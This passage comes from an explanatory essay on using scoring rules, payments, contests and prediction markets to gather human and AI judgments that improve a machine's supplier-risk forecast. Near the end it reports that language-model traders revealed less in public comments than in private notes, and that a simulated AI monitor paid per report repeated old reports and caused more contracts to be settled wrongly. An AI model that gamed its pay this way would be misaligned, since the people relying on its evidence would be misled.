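A probability is easy to score and can carry tacit knowledge. A reason lets the organiser notice that two managers heard the same story from the same driver. A fact, such as "The driver asked for cash to buy fuel on Tuesday", can be more useful because the organiser can check it and give it to the machine, which can then use it on every other question about the foundry. A manager who can only say "I don't trust them" has no such fact to offer, but may still be worth asking for a probability. Once the machine has a fact, that information is shared, and adding the manager's full adjustment would count it twice.

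An open invitation to add "anything else we should know" may produce little. *The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024) examines the average value of facts that a formula lacks, such as that a person it expects to go to the cinema has a broken leg. If people can't tell in advance which extra facts matter, the expected benefit of supplying a few well-chosen ones shrinks to zero as the number of possible facts grows. Under fairly mild conditions, an algorithm that sees 90% of the facts then beats a human who sees the most useful 10% once there are 14 or more facts. The result doesn't apply to someone who already knows that requests for cash tend to come before a failure, so the form should ask about specific warning signs, which experienced buyers can list.

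The machine also needs an indication of how reliable the new information is. Suppose its forecast has error variance P, and it receives an independent estimate with error variance ν. The best updated forecast moves a fraction P/(P + ν) of the way from the original forecast to the estimate. With P = 1 and ν = 0.25, it should move 80% of the way. If better research had already reduced P to 0.25, it should move only half of the way. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) uses this rule to study how AI models respond to a research note about a company's earnings with a stated margin of error. Few plant managers could state a variance, but they can say whether they saw something themselves or heard it secondhand.

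Some people know an upper or lower limit better than an exact figure. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) analyses a petrol station manager who caps a pricing algorithm at $5.00 a gallon because the station around the corner charges $4.80. The cap eventually stops helping if the algorithm steadily approaches the best answer as data accumulate and the human rule doesn't improve. It can still help when the algorithm lacks information about competitors, assumes the wrong kind of model or was trained on corrupted data. A foundry equivalent would be "at least 30% while the owner isn't answering the phone".

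### Finding people close to the facts

For decades, businesses have used software to predict demand for each product and let planners change the forecasts they disagree with. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four supply-chain companies, 75% of which planners had changed. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones made little difference and sometimes did harm. A fuller analysis, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes and colleagues, 2009), found that adjustments helped on average at three of the four companies. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were optimistic about sales.

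More recently, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products, and large downward adjustments again did well. For the foundry, the optimistic adjustments are those that lower the forecast chance of a missed shipment, so those are probably the ones to distrust.

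The size of an adjustment presumably matters because people make big changes when they have new information and small ones when they are tinkering. A stated reason should help separate the two, but the planners usually felt they had good reasons and were overconfident about them. Fildes and Goodwin note that some adjustments respond to sales and marketing information and others to a large error in the previous forecast. "We were far too low last month" is a reason, but the machine already has last month's figures. The form should ask for an event the machine couldn't have seen, and make it easy to answer that there is none.

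Seniority is a poor guide to who has such information. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they did, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most judges chose their overrides no better than at random. A better way to choose people is to work out who would see signs of trouble. The foundry's driver talks to the staff at the loading bay, the accounts clerk sees the foundry's late invoices and requests for early payment, and the inspector sees rough edges on the castings. These people also learn different things, so their reports overlap less than those of two managers who attend the same meetings.

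Asking several people is usually worthwhile. In *Predicting experimental results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2016), 208 academic experts forecast the results of 15 experimental treatments, and their average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individuals. But averaging can dilute information that only one person has. If the manager says 60% and four colleagues say 5%, the average is 16%. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) addresses this by also asking people to guess the others' average answer. Its estimate is three times the average forecast minus twice the average guess. If all five guess 5%, the estimate is 3 × 16 − 2 × 5 = 38%.

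*Leveraging Collective Advice-Taking Behavior to Infer Accuracy* describes another method. It groups similar first answers into clusters, shows everyone a piece of advice such as the group average, and uses their responses to infer which cluster is more accurate. But someone who sticks to their first answer may know something or may just be overconfident. Agarwal and colleagues found that people under-use AI advice mainly because they overrate their own information.

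### A question sheet for the foundry

Will the foundry miss its next shipment? It counts as a miss unless the goods-in log shows that the full order was in our loading bay by 5 p.m. on Friday 12 March.

**Part 1: before you see the model's forecast**

1. How likely is a miss? ____%
2. The model has read the date and quantity of every delivery from the foundry up to 1 March. Do you know anything relevant that isn't in those records? *Yes / No / I have a feeling I can't explain.* "No" is a useful answer. If you choose it, go to question 6.
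3. What have you seen or heard? Please list each fact separately. Examples are requests for cash or early payment, unanswered calls, staff leaving, and changes in the castings.
4. For each fact, when did it happen? Did you see it yourself, or who told you? How could we check it?
5. Suppose a model gave this shipment a 10% chance of a miss. Considering only your answers to questions 2 to 4, what would you change that to? ____%
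6. We are asking several other people. What do you think their average answer to question 1 will be? ____%
7. Do you have any personal or business connection with the foundry or its owner?

**Part 2: after we have saved your answers**

8. The model's forecast is 5%. What is your answer to question 1 now? ____% If you changed it, what made you do so? If the model's number reminded you of another fact, please add it here.

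## Paying people for improving on the machine's forecast

So far the manager has filled in the question sheet without pay. If the factory wants to pay, and can wait to see whether the shipment arrives, it should pay for improvement on the machine's forecast. A bonus simply for a good Brier score would pay anyone who copied the machine for the machine's accuracy, and the factory already has that forecast.

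### The machine as the first forecaster

A market scoring rule pays each person the score of their forecast minus the score of the forecast before it. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes it as a scoring rule that anyone can use at any time, as long as they agree to pay off the last person who used it. The organiser enters the machine's forecast first. With the log score, each later person receives

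payment = b × [ln(new probability of what happened) − ln(old probability of what happened)],

where b is a sum of money that sets the scale of every payment.

Suppose the machine gives another supplier a 30% chance of missing a shipment, a buyer at the factory thinks the chance is 60%, and b is $100. If the buyer changes the forecast to 60% and the supplier misses the shipment, the buyer receives 100 × ln(0.6/0.3) = $69.31. If the shipment arrives, the buyer pays 100 × ln(0.7/0.4) = $55.96. Based on the 60% estimate, the buyer expects to make 0.6 × 69.31 − 0.4 × 55.96 = $19.20.

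No other report does better. If the old forecast is m, and someone who believes p reports r, the payment to expect is

b × [p ln(r/m) + (1 − p) ln((1 − r)/(1 − m))].

The old forecast only adds a constant that the person cannot change. The rest of the expected payment is b times the expected log score, which is highest at r = p. When r = p, the bracket equals the information gained, in nats (0.192 here), which is zero if the person agrees with the machine and positive otherwise. Someone who also believes 30% gets nothing for leaving the forecast alone and would expect to lose $18.38 by moving it to 60%.

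A second buyer can move the forecast from 60% to 75%, gaining $22.31 if the shipment is missed and losing $47.00 if it isn't. If it is missed, the two buyers receive about $92 between them, the same amount one person would have received for moving the forecast from 30% to 75%. The intermediate scores cancel, so the sponsor's total payment depends only on the first and last forecasts, however many people take part.

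The sponsor loses most if the last forecast is certain and correct. It then loses 100 × ln(1/0.3) = $120.40 if the shipment is missed and $35.67 if it arrives. If the machine's 30% is right, the expected cost is at most $61.09, even if people always work out the answer. Hanson shows that a sponsor minimises its expected cost by starting from its own beliefs, which is a good reason to start with the machine's forecast.

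The more confident the machine's starting forecast, the more the sponsor could lose. The maximum loss is $299.57 if the forecast starts at 5% and $690.78 if it starts at 0.1%. An organiser with a fixed budget can keep the starting forecasts between 1% and 99%, add up the worst-case logarithms for all the questions, and set b to the budget divided by that total. For twenty questions that each start at 30%, the total is 24.1, so a budget of $5,000 allows a b of about $208.

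The logarithmic version has a further advantage when people have only partial knowledge. An accountant might know that a missed shipment would bankrupt the supplier, but not how likely one is. The accountant can bet on bankruptcy given a missed shipment without changing the forecast for the shipment itself. Hanson proves that only the logarithmic rule has this property when there are three or more possible outcomes.

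### Why a leaderboard of "edge" rewards accuracy

It may seem natural to go further and rank people by how far they beat the machine. On a common set of N questions, with the Brier score, each person's edge is

edge = (1/N) Σ [(machine − outcome)² − (person − outcome)²] = machine's Brier score − person's Brier score.

The first term is the same for everybody, so ranking people by edge is the same as ranking them by Brier score, as with the market price on ForecastBench. Vaticinus Research confirmed that the two rankings matched in every round it studied. They can differ if people choose their own questions, but only because some questions are harder than others, and fully adjusting for difficulty makes them match again.

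In the earlier example, the person who was right 70% of the time has an edge of 0.16 − 0.21 = −0.05, while the expert who always agreed with the machine has an edge of zero. The expert ranks first on the leaderboard, although only the other person's answers can improve the machine's forecast.

Subtracting the machine's score does change how much people earn. People who copy the machine earn nothing, and those who know less than it have a reason to stay out. Someone who sees the machine's forecast and combines it correctly with their own information earns exactly what that information is worth. But as the last section showed, people tend to average their forecast with the machine's whether or not they know anything new.

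### Paying for what a report adds

The organiser can do the combining instead, and pay for each report's marginal contribution. Once the question resolves, the organiser scores the combined forecast with and without each person's report, and pays that person b times the difference. A report that copies the machine earns nothing because it doesn't change the combined forecast. The 70% person is paid for lowering the combined forecast's Brier score from 0.160 to 0.143.

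When two people know the same thing, the choice of rule matters a great deal. Suppose two buyers have heard the same news, which on its own justifies a move from 30% to 60%, and the combining formula recognises that their reports overlap. With b at $100, they can expect:

| Payment rule | First buyer | Second buyer | Sponsor's expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each buyer scored against the machine | $19.20 | $19.20 | $38.41 |
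| Market scoring rule | $19.20 | $0 | $19.20 |
| Marginal contribution, leaving one out | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Shapley value | $9.60 | $9.60 | $19.20 |

When two buyers report the same news, leaving out either one doesn't change the forecast, so a rule that pays people for the difference their report makes gives both nothing for information that the sponsor values. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging a person's contribution over every order in which people could have reported. Each buyer comes first in half of the orders, so they split the credit. The market scoring rule pays whoever reports first, which gives people reasons to time their trades strategically.

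If the formula doesn't account for the overlap, it multiplies the odds twice and gives 84%. Under the leave-one-out rule, each buyer is then credited with moving the forecast from 60% to 84% and expects to lose $16.46 for telling the truth. The organiser needs a sound combining formula before paying anyone by contribution.

The formula also affects what people report. If it averages the buyer's number with the machine's 30%, a buyer who believes 60% does best to say 90%, because that brings the average to 60%. Marginal payment rewards people for moving the combined forecast to where they think it belongs, so they earn the most by reporting honestly only if the formula gives an honest report the right weight. Fitting the weights on earlier questions helps.

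A fixed prize fund also makes it harder to pay people for their contribution. *Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions* (2025) rewards accuracy instead, because contribution payments conflict with other properties its designers wanted, including a balanced budget. As a result, rewards differ little between sellers, which weakens the incentive to improve. The paper points to an alternative in which the client pays in proportion to the improvement over its own baseline and divides the money using Shapley values. The factory can do this easily, because it has a baseline and can let the total vary.

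Contribution is also harder to measure than accuracy. Vaticinus Research split each round's questions in half at random and ranked the language-model entries on each half. The Brier rankings had a reliability of 0.87, compared with 0.09 for rankings by incremental information. Luck in payments can average out over many questions, but a title for "most original forecaster" after one season would depend largely on luck. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) makes the more modest proposal that hubs collecting infectious disease forecasts publish each model's improvement on the combined forecast beside its accuracy.

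### Numerai's payouts

Numerai, a hedge fund, has for years paid outsiders for what they contribute to its forecasts. Participants train models on its encrypted stock-market data and submit predictions about shares, and the fund trades on a weighted average of these predictions, called the Meta Model. Since participants compete mainly through machine learning, the case shows more about paying for novelty than about drawing out hunches.

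Numerai's *Meta Model Contribution (MMC)* gives the calculation. The fund puts a participant's predictions and the Meta Model on the same scale, subtracts the part of the predictions that is a multiple of the Meta Model, and measures how the remainder varies with the shares' later performance. In the earlier example of an outcome made up of X and U, if the Meta Model is X, the subtraction removes all of a submission of X and none of a submission of U.

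Participants stake the fund's cryptocurrency, NMR, on their predictions, and the Meta Model weights each submission by its stake. So the more money people stake on the same idea, the more of that idea the Meta Model already contains, and the less each of them earns from it. This roughly divides credit among participants without computing Shapley values.

Under the rules in Numerai's *Staking*, for rounds from 6 November 2026, the return on a stake is

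8 × correlation with the target + 32 × contribution to the Meta Model,

with a maximum gain of 200% and a maximum loss of 100%. Both scores first remove what a set of common factors explains. A participant with a correlation of 0.02 and a contribution of 0.01 gains 48%. If the contribution is −0.01 instead, the participant loses 16%, even though the predictions were right on average. Numerai destroys the lost tokens, so it doesn't profit directly from a participant's mistakes.

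Numerai used to let participants choose to be paid for correlation alone, and many large stakers did so while persistently making the Meta Model worse. According to Numerai's *Changing scoring payouts again to MMC only*, stakes earned an average of 30.65% over a year in which the Meta Model and the fund did poorly. Numerai already had benchmark models with good correlation, so it was paying for correlation it could produce itself. It announced a plan to drop correlation from payouts entirely, but the current formula includes it again with a smaller multiplier.

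In the same announcement, the fund dropped a more direct measure, the effect of each participant's predictions on its final portfolio. That measure depended on trading settings that changed over time, and participants couldn't see how it worked. They can compute the current measure themselves. A contest organiser faces the same choice between scoring a report by its exact value to the business and using a simpler score that people can check.

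A recent Numerai rule, planned for rounds from 14 November, would cut the winnings of participants whose predictions change a lot between rounds. Participants with an average "churn" of 0.2 would keep about 54% of their winnings, and those with no history would keep 0.02%. This rule would work badly for the factory, because a plant manager's best information is a sudden change after months of having nothing to report.

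### Prizes for the top rank

Many contests instead give a prize to whoever scores best. Suppose ten people all believe that a shipment has a 60% chance of being missed. If they all report 60%, they tie, and each has a 10% chance of the prize. If one of them reports 99% instead, that person wins whenever the shipment is missed, so their chance of the prize rises to 60%.

The others can reason in the same way. The reports stop changing when six people say 100% and four say 0%. Each then has a 10% chance of winning again, and nobody gains by switching. The average report is still 60%, but the organiser can no longer tell a buyer who believes 60% from one who believes 90%.

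This happens in real contests. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes the winner of a 2017 basketball forecasting contest on the data-science site Kaggle, who modelled what competitors were likely to submit and then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. Numerai also used to pay a leaderboard bonus, but phased it out mainly because someone could game it to guarantee a high payout, as Numerai's *MMC* explains.

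A longer contest doesn't necessarily fix the problem. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, prove that however many questions a contest has, the best forecaster can have a reason to protect a lead by giving more moderate forecasts than they believe. They also find that two contestants will be roughly honest if they are unsure enough about each other's ability and the outcomes.

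Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a single winner can always make honesty the uniquely best choice unless it picks the winner partly by chance. Their remedy is a lottery:

1. When a question resolves, give each of the n people a score of 1 minus their Brier score, so that scores run from 0 to 1.
2. Start everyone with a 1/n chance of winning that question.
3. Add 1/n times the difference between the person's score and the average score of the others. The chances still add up to 1.
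4. Draw a winner for the question using those chances.
5. After the last question, give the prize to whoever won the most draws, and break ties at random.

If the same ten people all answer honestly, each again has a 10% chance of winning the draw. Someone who says 100% while the rest say 60% has an 11.6% chance if the shipment is missed but only 3.6% if it arrives, or 8.4% on average, so exaggerating no longer helps. The log score won't work because it has no lower limit and could make someone's chance of winning negative. The questions also need to be unrelated. If they aren't, the organiser can pick one at random and award the prize using only that question's draw.

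The lottery is very noisy. In a draw among n people, even a perfect forecaster has at most a 2/n chance of winning, which is 20% with ten people and 2% with a hundred. If one of ten people has a Brier score 0.05 better than the average of the others, that person can expect to win 10.5 draws over 100 questions, and each of the others about 9.9. Luck alone typically shifts anyone's total by about three.

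Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, calculate how many questions are enough to pick a forecaster close to the best. For ten people, a margin of 0.1 on the Brier scale and a 10% risk of error, their bounds are about 26,500 questions for the lottery and about 920 for picking the top scorer if everybody were honest. These are worst-case guarantees, so fewer may be enough, but few organisers have even 920 questions. They also propose a compromise that adds less randomness than the lottery. It needs far fewer questions, and people do best by reporting something close to what they believe, though not always exactly that.

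*WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that nobody seems to have used either method in a major competition, partly because organisers dislike choosing winners at random. It proposes scoring each person against the average forecast of the most accurate other people instead of against the raw outcome. A forecaster who gives 6% to something that then happens still scores well if the average of those others was 4%. In data from two tournaments, including the US government's Hybrid Forecasting Competition, these scores predicted people's accuracy on new questions better than ordinary scores did.

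Scoring people by how close they come to the best other forecasters is a sensible way to find general skill, but a poor way to reward private information. If the manager gives the foundry a 60% chance of failing and the best of the others give it 5%, the manager takes a penalty of 0.55² = 0.30 even if the foundry fails. Someone who guesses what the others will say does better. An organiser who wants the driver's story about fuel would be safer offering no top prize and paying everyone by score.

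### People who can't afford to lose

One problem with paying by score is that the buyer in the first example owes $55.96 if the shipment arrives, and few employees would agree to that. But if the factory forgives losses, employees can gain by misreporting. A buyer who agrees with the machine's 30% chance of a missed shipment could say 100% and collect $120.40 if the shipment is missed, for an expected payment of $36.12.

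One solution is a deposit, which is how Numerai's stakes work. The deposit has to limit how far a person can move the forecast. With $20 and a b of $100, a buyer can raise it from 30% to 42.7% at most, because moving it further could lose them more than $20. Someone with strong information but little money then can't move the forecast as far as their information justifies. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, also wants to let people use earlier bets as collateral, which helps those who have already moved forecasts in the right direction.

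Even people who can pay may stop short of reporting the probability they believe. Suppose the buyer has $200 in total and values each doubling of wealth equally, a common model of risk aversion. That buyer would report about 50% instead of 60%, giving up some expected profit for a smaller possible loss. Smaller payments reduce this distortion. With b at $10, the same buyer would report nearly 59%.

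The organiser can solve both problems by paying in chances to win a fixed prize. For example, each person could have a separate draw for $200, with a chance of winning equal to

½ + ½ × (machine's Brier score − person's Brier score).

Copying the machine gives a 50% chance of winning. The buyer, who believes there is a 60% chance that the shipment will be missed, has a 66.5% chance of winning if it is missed and 36.5% if it arrives. That averages 54.5%, and no other report gives a higher average. Nobody owes money. People who dislike risk still want the highest chance of winning, so they have no reason to misreport their beliefs. But the organiser spends about $100 on every participant, including those who know nothing, to give the buyer an extra $9 of expected reward. It should therefore invite only people likely to know something.

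The payment date can also distort forecasts. A question such as "Will the foundry close this year?" can resolve "yes" next week but "no" only in December. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) proves that rules that otherwise reward honesty stop doing so when forecasters value later payments less and are paid as soon as the event occurs. Under the log score, a buyer who believes the chance is 60% and values money at the end of the year at 80% of money next week does best by reporting about 65%. The factory can avoid this by paying everyone in December, whatever happens.

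### Paying people to find things out

The foundry manager already knows about the fuel and the phone calls. Moving the forecast from 5% to 60% is worth 1.14 nats by the manager's own estimate. Even with b at $5, the manager expects to earn $5.72 for filling in the form, which might be enough for ten minutes' work.

Information that someone still has to gather is much more expensive. Suppose a buyer agrees with the machine's 30% forecast but could visit the supplier, at a cost of $60 in time and travel. One time in three, the buyer would find signs of trouble and raise the forecast to 60%. Otherwise the visit would be reassuring and the buyer would lower it to 15%. With b at $100, the first result is worth an expected $19.20 and the second $6.11, so the visit earns $10.47 on average. That is less than the $60 it costs, so the buyer doesn't go.

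The visit becomes worthwhile only when b reaches about $573, at which point the sponsor's largest loss is about $690. Below that level, the sponsor gets no visit. With b at $100, even a visit that settled the question would earn an average of only $61.09. If the machine had started at 5%, that average would fall to $19.85, so a small b gives people especially little reason to check forecasts the machine is confident about.

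Pilot results give a rough idea of the payments to expect. If people can improve the machine's forecast by 0.09 nats per question, as superforecasters did with the market price in July 2024, they earn about $9 for each one when b is $100. An organiser who wants an hour of skilled work on each question needs a much larger b, and can reserve it for questions where a better forecast could change a decision.

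If three people made the same visit and shared the credit equally, b would have to be three times as large to cover each person's cost. It's cheaper to send one person, pay the $60 directly, and add a small score-based payment to give them a reason to report their findings honestly.

Contests should pay for a particular job rather than for each report, because paying per report encourages people to write more of them. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Market Is the Reward*, simulated a market in which a monitor gathered evidence used to decide how contracts paid out. When the monitor earned a fee for each report instead of for new evidence, it repeated old reports, and wrongly settled contracts rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulated market.

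## Running markets where people and AI systems trade together

The market scoring rule already works as a small market, because each person moves a shared forecast and collects the change in its score. Organisers usually present it as trading in shares. The sponsor offers shares that pay $1 if the supplier misses the shipment, and a formula raises the price a little with each purchase. A buyer who puts the chance at 60% keeps buying until the next share costs 60 cents, so anyone can read the price as a probability.

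On exchanges such as Polymarket and its US-regulated rival Kalshi, people mostly trade with one another rather than with a sponsor, so one trader's winnings are another's losses. AI systems can trade both on these exchanges and in markets where traders deal with a sponsor.

### How a price collects what people know

Suppose a supplier will miss its shipment if at least two of three things have gone wrong: its furnace, its truck and its delivery of scrap metal. Each had a 50% chance of going wrong, and all three did. Three buyers each know about a different one, and they can trade a contract that pays $1 if the shipment is missed. The first buyer knows that the furnace is down and buys until the price reaches 75 cents. If the furnace had been working, this buyer would have stopped at 25 cents, so the second buyer can tell from the price that the furnace is down, without the two having talked.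 The second buyer also knows that the truck has broken down, and so buys until the price reaches $1.

The same kind of traders can fail on a different question. Suppose a pump fits together only if its housing and cover follow the same version of the drawings, old or new. One buyer has seen the housing and another has seen the cover, and each part is equally likely to be either version. Whichever version each buyer saw, the chance of a match is still 50%. The price therefore stays at 50 cents, even though the two buyers could find the answer by briefly telling each other what they saw.

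The economist Michael Ostrovsky worked out in 2012 which contracts avoid this trap. A contract is "separable" if no combination of starting beliefs and price makes every trader's own estimate equal the price while the contract's value is still uncertain. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, states the theorem that under market scoring rules, the price of a separable contract ends up where the traders' pooled information would put it. This holds for any starting price and in every equilibrium, even if traders act strategically, but it assumes fully rational traders and unlimited rounds.

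The pump contract isn't separable, though it fails completely only when the odds are exactly even. If each part had a 60% chance of being the old version, the first buyer would move the price to 60 or 40 cents, and the second could work out the answer from that. At 51%, the price would move to 51 or 49 cents, a difference nobody could tell from noise in a real market. The organiser can avoid the problem by asking about each part separately. As a rule of thumb, a question is safer if each fact pushes the answer in the same direction whatever the other facts are.

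### When people trade early and when they wait

Ostrovsky's theorem guarantees that the information will arrive eventually, but a manager who has to place a factory's order by Friday also needs to know when. The timing depends on whether a person's information is worth more before or after other people have traded.

Suppose two managers each judge correctly, 80% of the time, whether a supplier is in trouble, and their judgments are independent given the supplier's true condition. If the price starts at 50% and b, the sum that scales the payments, is $100, the first to trade expects to earn $19.27 and the second $12.65, so each has a reason to trade before the other.

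Now suppose a shipment will arrive only if both the furnace and the truck are working, and each has an independent 50% chance of working. One buyer knows whether the furnace works, and the other knows whether the truck does. The first to trade moves the price of "arrives" from 25% to either 50% or zero, and expects a profit of $21.58. The second then knows whether the shipment will arrive and expects a profit of $34.66, so each buyer would rather trade second.

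The computer scientist Yiling Chen and co-workers proved a general version of this contrast in *Gaming Prediction Markets* (2010). Under the logarithmic rule, if signals are conditionally independent, honest trading at the first opportunity is the only equilibrium. If the signals are unconditionally independent, as with the furnace and the truck, honest trading isn't an equilibrium. Traders may wait, or they may bluff by pushing the price the wrong way, letting someone else trade on the false impression, and then coming back to collect the reward for correcting the price.

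Chen's group suggested shrinking the payments over time, so that people who wait earn less. A simpler option for a contest inside a company is to collect everyone's answer before showing any of them, as the foundry question sheet does, and to let each person report for money only once, so that nobody can use one report to set up a later trade.

### What language models do with private clues

Both theorems assume that traders can work out what a price reveals about other people's knowledge. Galanis tested whether language models can do this. Three models traded in turn, for three, six or nine rounds, on whether a company's profits would pass a target. Three facts decided the answer, such as whether sales in a particular country would exceed a million, and each was equally likely to be true or false. The models knew how the facts determined the answer and which trader held which clues, but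 not the contents of the other traders' clues. The prompt also included how far various trades would move the price, so the models didn't need to calculate this.

| Difficulty | Clues per trader | "Yes" wins if | Facts that were true | Ideal price of "yes" after each of the first three trades | Median probability given to the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 1 | at least two are true | all three | 75%, 100%, 100% | nearly 100% |
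| Medium | 1 | all three are true | the first two | 25%, 50%, 0% | nearly 100% |
| Hard | 1 | all three are true | all three | 25%, 50%, 100% | 73% |
| Very hard | 2 | exactly two are true | all three | 50%, 50%, 0% | 50% |

The easy version is the same puzzle as the furnace, truck and scrap metal. The very hard version adapts an old riddle about people who can see everyone's hat but their own. The third trader has to infer something from the second trader leaving the price unchanged. The models could describe the riddle when Galanis asked about it separately, but none seemed to recognise it in the market.

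These results come from 1,772 markets that Galanis ran in January 2026 with eight fairly small or inexpensive models. The averages are much worse than the medians because some markets ended with almost all the probability on the wrong answer. In about 19% of the very hard markets, the final price put the probability of the correct answer below about two in a billion. More capable models led to fewer of these extreme errors but didn't improve the typical market.

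In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better than before on the three easier versions. On the hardest version they failed about as often, but they stayed near 50% instead of being confidently wrong, which harms an organiser far less. Later models may have overcome this limit.

Letting the models post public comments made no difference to accuracy, and in 99% of markets their comments revealed less than their private notes. One would expect this from traders who profit from knowing what others don't. An organiser who wants the facts behind a price should therefore ask and pay for them separately.

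People are not a high standard for comparison, since most manage only one or two steps of reasoning about what others know. Galanis also cites Page and Siemroth's analysis of 664 experimental markets with human traders, in which prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of the private.

### The reward for finding things out

So far the traders have had their information for free. In 1980, the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out a problem that arises when traders have to pay for it. Suppose a visit to a supplier costs $60 and the market price immediately reflects whatever a visitor learns. Someone who stays home and reads the price knows as much as the visitor and is $60 better off. So nobody visits, and the price no longer reflects what a visit would reveal, which makes visiting profitable again. The market can settle only in between, where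 the price reveals part of what visitors learn and they keep enough of an advantage to cover their costs.

A sponsor can get around this by paying the first visitor for moving the price. In the last section's example, that required a b of about $573. On an exchange without a sponsor, the money has to come from less informed traders.

AI traders can reduce the reward, because a visit is worth less if a machine has already guessed most of what the visitor will find. Hajime Shimao's *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (November 2026) models a market in which every investor has the same public records and an imperfect private clue. Better AI gives an investor no extra data, only a better reading of the records. The amount an investor trades in response to a clue is

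β / (γ × v),

where β is how much the clue changes the investor's forecast, v is the uncertainty that remains, and γ is the investor's caution about risk. Better analysis of the records lowers β, since the clue has less left to explain. It also lowers v, which encourages larger trades. Shimao proves that the first effect wins when the clue concerns whatever drives the payoff.

In an earlier example, better research cut the forecast's error variance from 1 to 0.25, so the forecast should move only 50% of the way to a new estimate instead of 80%. If the payoff also has an unpredictable part with a variance of 1, the remaining variance falls only from 1.2 to 1.125, and the response to the clue drops by a third, from 0.67 to 0.44 (with γ set to 1).

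In Shimao's model market, the precision with which prices reveal private news falls from 2.47 before advanced AI arrives to 2.26 when investors first deploy it, and then to 2.07 after everyone retrains on the new prices. In one example, much of the second drop comes from investors who haven't bought the better AI but have retrained on prices that other people's AI changed.

The same prices become more useful to people with weak tools, because they reflect conclusions those people couldn't have reached themselves. As advanced AI spreads through the calculated market, the information prices add to the best public analysis falls by about 13%, while the information they give a less capable observer rises by about 36%. Shimao found smaller shifts in the same directions when neural networks did the trading. The 13% fall is the relevant figure for a contest organiser who already has a strong machine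 forecast.

In the neural-network market, the benefit of upgrading to better AI also fell by 44%, from 0.0213 to 0.0119 in the model's units. This is the Grossman–Stiglitz argument applied to computing, since nobody needs to pay for analysis that rivals' trades have already put into the price. Shimao's investors get their clues for free, so the model shows people trading less on what they know but doesn't test whether fewer would look for new information. The 44% figure therefore doesn't measure a fall in the reward for visiting a supplier.

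Evidence from outside the simulations is modest. Shimao tested 58,807 quarterly earnings forecasts and found that adding current market data reduced the error of a simple model by 0.60% and that of a richer model by 0.14%. In 50 other cases, GPT-6.1 Sol responded about 6% less than the older GPT-5.2 to a hypothetical private research estimate. Both results fit the theory, but neither measures AI traders' effect on real prices.

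Galanis cites work by Weller suggesting that algorithmic trading can discourage people from gathering information, but also a theoretical model by Dugast and Foucault in which more abundant data makes prices more informative. Chen and colleagues, in their paper on market design, cite a finding that GPT-4's predictions of share prices from company news have become less accurate as more traders use language models. This suggests that competition erodes the profit from reading public news.

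An organiser can protect the reward for private information by starting the price at the machine's forecast, so that nobody earns anything for repeating the machine's analysis. The organiser can also take people's reports before AI systems start trading, which stops faster traders from getting in first. If the regression test from the pilot shows the market price adding less and less to the machine's forecast, the organiser may be paying for a market that just copies that forecast.

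### Markets on whether research findings hold up

Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, let people and algorithms trade together for real money. Traders bet on whether published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the study. There were 30 findings, five from each of six social-science fields. The 97 human traders were mostly academics and doctoral students in those fields. They received the papers two days early and had $25 to invest in each 12-hour market, though only one market in each set of five paid out.

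The markets ran in April 2023, before the replication results were public. The algorithms, which weren't language models, each represented one of 402 earlier replication attempts and bought shares when a new paper resembled that attempt on 41 features, such as the strength of the statistical evidence.

Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that the hybrid markets matched or outperformed the agent-only ones in every field except marketing and education. They measure accuracy by mean absolute error, the average distance between forecast and outcome. This measure can reward false certainty, as shown in the first section. The Brier scores here are calculated from the final prices they published. Human-only markets covered just three of the fields.

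| Market | Findings | On the right side of 50% | Mean absolute error | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-only | 30 | 17 | 0.470 | 0.249 |
| Hybrid | 30 | 16 | 0.454 | 0.246 |
| Agent-only, three fields | 15 | 8 | 0.484 | 0.262 |
| Hybrid, three fields | 15 | 7 | 0.453 | 0.258 |
| Human-only, three fields | 15 | 9 | 0.443 | 0.244 |

Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, and none of these markets did clearly better than that. The agent-only market gave all 30 findings a probability between 61% and 76%, in effect forecasting that every finding would replicate, and 17 did. Adding people spread the prices out, from 35% to 90%, but barely improved their accuracy. The human-only result is also uncertain, because one sociology price is listed in the results as 0.23 but counted there as a forecast that the finding would replicate. If the price was really 0.77, the human-only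 Brier score improves to 0.208.

With so few findings, the differences could easily be due to luck. The design also gave people little chance to contribute private information, since they and the algorithms worked from the same papers. A researcher might still know that a laboratory is careless, but most participants told the organisers they had traded on their general beliefs about whether the claim would replicate. Others followed price trends, and some made no trades.

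### Paying for evidence in a simulated market

Chen and colleagues call markets HyperMarkets when AI systems do jobs besides trading, such as supplying prices, gathering evidence or settling contracts. In their simulation, up to 60 contracts on whether datasets would be released traded for 12 days. A sponsor divided a fixed budget among a monitor who gathered evidence, the market maker's subsidy, and reviews of how contracts settled. Strong and weak AI agents traded on people's behalf alongside a group of slower traders.

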